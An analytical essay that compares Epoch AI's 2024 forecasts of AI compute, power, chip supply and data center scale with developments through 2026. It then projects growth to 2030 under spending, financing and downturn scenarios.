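| Data center GPUs get about 20% of leading-edge wafers | AI takes just under 60% of N3 |
| Packaging capacity grows 30–100% a year | About 115% a year in 2024–2025, then perhaps 30–60% in 2026 |
| The largest campus has 1–5 GW by 2030 | About 1.2 GW in November 2026 |
| US data centers have about 30 GW for AI in 2030 | Chips sold by the end of 2025 could already need up to 22 GW |
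| Power per H100-equivalent falls from 1.7 kW to about 1.0 kW by 2026 | 1.0–1.9 kW at the newest sites |

The assumption about wafers was the least accurate. In 2024, H100s needed only about 5% of TSMC's N5 capacity, and Epoch AI thought wafers were unlikely to become the main limit. It considered that AI might take most of the output of leading-edge fabs, as Apple did with around 90% of N3 output in 2023, but left this out of its main forecast. By March 2026, wafers were one of the main shortages. Accelerators have probably passed 20% of N3, even without the other data center chips included in the 60% figure.

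This mistake doesn't lower the forecast for 2030. Wafers ran short because AI companies bought more of them than Epoch AI expected, and those wafers became chips. Epoch AI estimated that training runs could reach 10^30 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP in an extreme case where GPUs got all of TSMC's 5-nanometer and newer capacity. But AI companies are taking wafers from other products sooner than the forecast implied, which leaves fewer to take later, so growth late in the decade depends more on new fabs.

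The total computing power of chips sold has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year, which is within the forecast range of 1.9 to 2.9. That range assumes that the number of chips would grow by 30–100% a year and that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the last.

The 2024 forecast's power estimate was too low. The United States has received 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022, so its share of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 22 gigawatts at full load. Not all of those chips were running, but the total could easily pass 30 gigawatts in 2026 or 2027, rather than in 2030 as forecast. The forecast relied mainly on what utilities and analysts expected the grid to supply, but developers turned to on-site generation.

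Campus sizes are also ahead of schedule. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to about 1.2 gigawatts, so the site has already reached the low end of the range for 2030. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should have 2,263 megawatts of computing equipment in 2028, or about 2.7 gigawatts in total.

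Training compute has followed the trend closely. GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP is 19 times the 2024 figure, or about fourfold growth a year. To reach 2 × 10^29 by late 2030, the largest run would have to keep growing 3.8-fold a year. Epoch AI may therefore be right about the size of the largest run but wrong about what limits it.

### Later forecasts

In 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest training runs would need 4–16 gigawatts if developers stayed on trend. This is an estimate of demand, not of what suppliers could deliver. The 6 gigawatts in the 2024 forecast is near the bottom of that range.

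Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, also extends trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy, then looks for reasons any of them might stop before 2030. It found no compelling ones, and projected that the largest models in 2030 would use 1,000 times as much training compute as the leading models at the time of writing. The clusters to train them would cost about $200 billion each. This method works well while growth is steady, but it gives little warning of a change. Epoch AI named investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most likely causes of a change.

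Another Epoch AI essay from 2025 argued that growth would slow because larger projects take longer. Investors are reluctant to spend hundreds of billions of dollars at once, so they fund one stage, watch the returns, and decide on the next. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to a project's lead time, and the delays accumulate. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

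The slowdown hadn't appeared by 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, triple its 2025 spending, and lenders financed large projects for Anthropic before its revenue had caught up. The slowdown may still come later, because a company can rent chips or convert existing factory lines for only a few years before it has to wait for new fabs.

Epoch AI also tracks individual data centers through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It estimates that the computing power of the largest site doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. This estimate is based on only ten data points, and when Epoch AI varied them within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

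The sites now under construction suggest slower growth. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 (about 1.1 million H100-equivalents) until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should then reach 3.7 million around January 2028. The record for compute at a single site would have grown about 2.2-fold a year from mid-2026, leaving it some 30% below the earlier trend. The record for power grew 2.3-fold a year until 2026, but the construction schedule that Epoch AI published in September implies growth of only about 1.6-fold a year until May 2028.

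These site forecasts are the most concrete available, but they stop at 2028 because builders haven't started on most of the sites that will open later. Announced plans are much less reliable. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centers above 100 megawatts, and that only half of those will reach their planned power. It therefore estimates that about 25% of the planned power will be in use. That is probably too low, since sites that fall short of their plans will still use some power.

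Slower growth in the size of the largest single site also doesn't limit the largest training run, because a company can link several sites. China is further behind on data center size. Huawei's Horinger data center has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

### How leading labs can outgrow the world

A lab can increase its compute faster than the world does by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using at the end of 2025:

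| Lab | Compute used, in millions of H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. About 16 million would have been running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. On these estimates, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's working AI compute. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers, open models, and systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements for Meta's users.

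OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs together start with 20% of the total and grow fourfold a year while the total triples. Their share would rise by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% in five.

An AI company can increase its compute partly by renting chips that someone else was using, which doesn't add to the world's total. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

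Labs' share of the world's compute can't rise forever, and other users will pay to keep some of it. Once a lab's share stops rising, its compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For the world's compute to grow fourfold a year while a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year, from about $1 trillion in 2027 to over $7 trillion in 2029, which is around 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

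The largest training runs have more room to grow than total compute does, because a lab can also give one run a larger share of its own chips. *AI in 2030* estimated that a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute while it lasted. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and installed compute 2.3-fold, as that report projected, that share would reach 26%, the 2024 forecast's central estimate of the maximum, in about three and a half years. A lab that went that far would have much less compute for experiments and serving customers. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025.

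### Will customers want that much compute?

Demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. Epoch AI based its estimate of demand on unusually heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or roughly 1 million output tokens per person each day. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used tokens at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second.

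Most engineers probably don't use AI heavily yet. Token counts can also rise without a matching rise in demand for chips, because small models use far less compute per token than the large ones they replace, and lower prices encourage people to use more tokens. Epoch AI therefore expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models while everyday users move to smaller ones.

Revenue is better evidence, because it measures what customers will pay. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Growth that fast can't last long, but it makes demand unlikely to be the limit in the next year or two. By 2030, demand will depend on whether AI does enough valuable work to justify trillions of dollars in spending.

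### Can companies keep paying for it?

Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow has grown 23%. Epoch AI calculated in June that, if these trends continued, the companies' combined spending would exceed their cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already exceeded its cash flow, and Amazon's was about to. Alphabet's would follow in early 2027, Meta's later that year and Microsoft's in 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's cash flow after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

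All five companies are still profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its useful life. They are also increasingly borrowing, leasing or selling shares (FactSet, 2026). If they had to rely on operating cash alone, their spending could grow only 23% a year. Because each dollar buys 32–49% more compute every year, new compute would then grow by about 60–80% a year instead of 150%.

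AI labs have less cash, so they depend more on lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt financing Anthropic's expansion. In the largest deal, a company created for the deal borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which produces the TPUs, has promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

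Most of the debt covered by Broadcom's promise pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion, with similar support from Google, paid for five data centers. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit, since investors had lent this much to support a young company, some of it without a guarantee.

The guarantees may be less valuable in a downturn. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic might struggle to pay just as the used chips lost resale value and Broadcom's sales fell. Google's advertising income makes its guarantee safer.

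The Information argues instead that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection that data center demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030 and puts the cost of meeting it at close to $7 trillion. Analysts expect the largest cloud companies to spend $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. That is about $5.4 trillion over five years, so other companies and lenders would have to provide the rest.

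24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip stocks lost about a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, and that investors worried about both financing and the returns on AI spending. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares and may make lenders more cautious, though profitable companies can still spend their own cash. Epoch AI's argument that financing would be easy to get predates these falls.

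### How large the world's stock could get

The table below turns growth rates into totals. It starts with 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, of which 10 million were added that year. It assumes that new chips need 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2026, including overheads, that computation per watt improves by 40% a year after that, and that no chips are retired.

| Growth in the compute added each year | Stock at the end of 2030 | New power needed, 2026–2030 |
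|---|---|---|
| None | 65 million | 35 GW |
| 50% | 215 million | 105 GW |
| 100% | 635 million | 280 GW |
| 150% (the recent rate) | 1.6 billion | 655 GW |

AI compute probably can't keep growing at its recent rate through 2030. That would require about 300 gigawatts of new power in 2030 alone, equal to a quarter of all US generating capacity in 2024. The IEA's forecast of 120 gigawatts of new data center capacity by the end of the decade would support growth of a little over 50% a year. SemiAnalysis expects construction totaling about 240 gigawatts in the United States alone, which would support growth of about 90% a year.

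The spending forecasts fall between the table's 50% and 100% cases. If AI's share of the cloud companies' budgets stays the same and a dollar buys 32–49% more computing each year, the spending analysts expect would produce a stock of about 350–540 million H100-equivalents. This buildout would need 180–265 gigawatts of new power, well above the IEA's figure. The spending forecasts and the IEA's figure can therefore both be right only if chip efficiency improves faster than it has so far.

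Chip supply could probably support the middle cases, though not easily. If the amount of compute added each year keeps doubling, it will be 32 times as large in 2030 as in 2025. If computing power per wafer rises 30% a year, AI companies would need about 8.6 times as many leading-edge wafers as in 2025. They could get nearly all of them by raising their share of supply from 10% to 80%, if phone and PC makers gave up enough of theirs. AI chips already use about 90% of HBM, so more of this memory would have to come from new production lines or from capacity that now makes ordinary DRAM.

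A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP fits within these totals. Epoch AI estimated that it would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents. That is about 14% of the world's stock at the start of 2030 if additions grow 50% a year, and 6% if they double each year.

### If investment falls

A fall in spending would slow growth in the stock of AI compute without stopping it. Suppose companies add 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026, then halve their spending in 2027 while a dollar buys 40% more compute. They would still add 17.5 million in 2027, and the stock would grow by 43%.

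Money would then limit how much gets built, and most of the physical shortages would ease together. Chip rental prices would fall, and owners would switch off old chips that no longer earned enough to cover their electricity, which would free power for newer ones. Queues for grid connections would shorten as developers dropped speculative projects. Companies that depend on borrowing would probably stop building first, while the largest cloud companies could keep buying and might get chips at lower prices.

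The length of the slump determines what runs short afterward. If orders recovered within a year or so, TSMC would probably have finished most of the fabs due to open in 2027 and 2028, but few large gas plants would be ready before 2028. Chips could then be easier to get than power.

If a slump lasted several years, TSMC and the memory makers would probably cancel or postpone their next fabs, just as turbine makers cut back after demand collapsed in the early 2000s. Once they have money again, developers can install small turbines and finish a data center in a year or two, but a new fab takes three to five years. Chips would then be the tightest limit again, and a shortage that began in 2029 or 2030 would last well into the 2030s.
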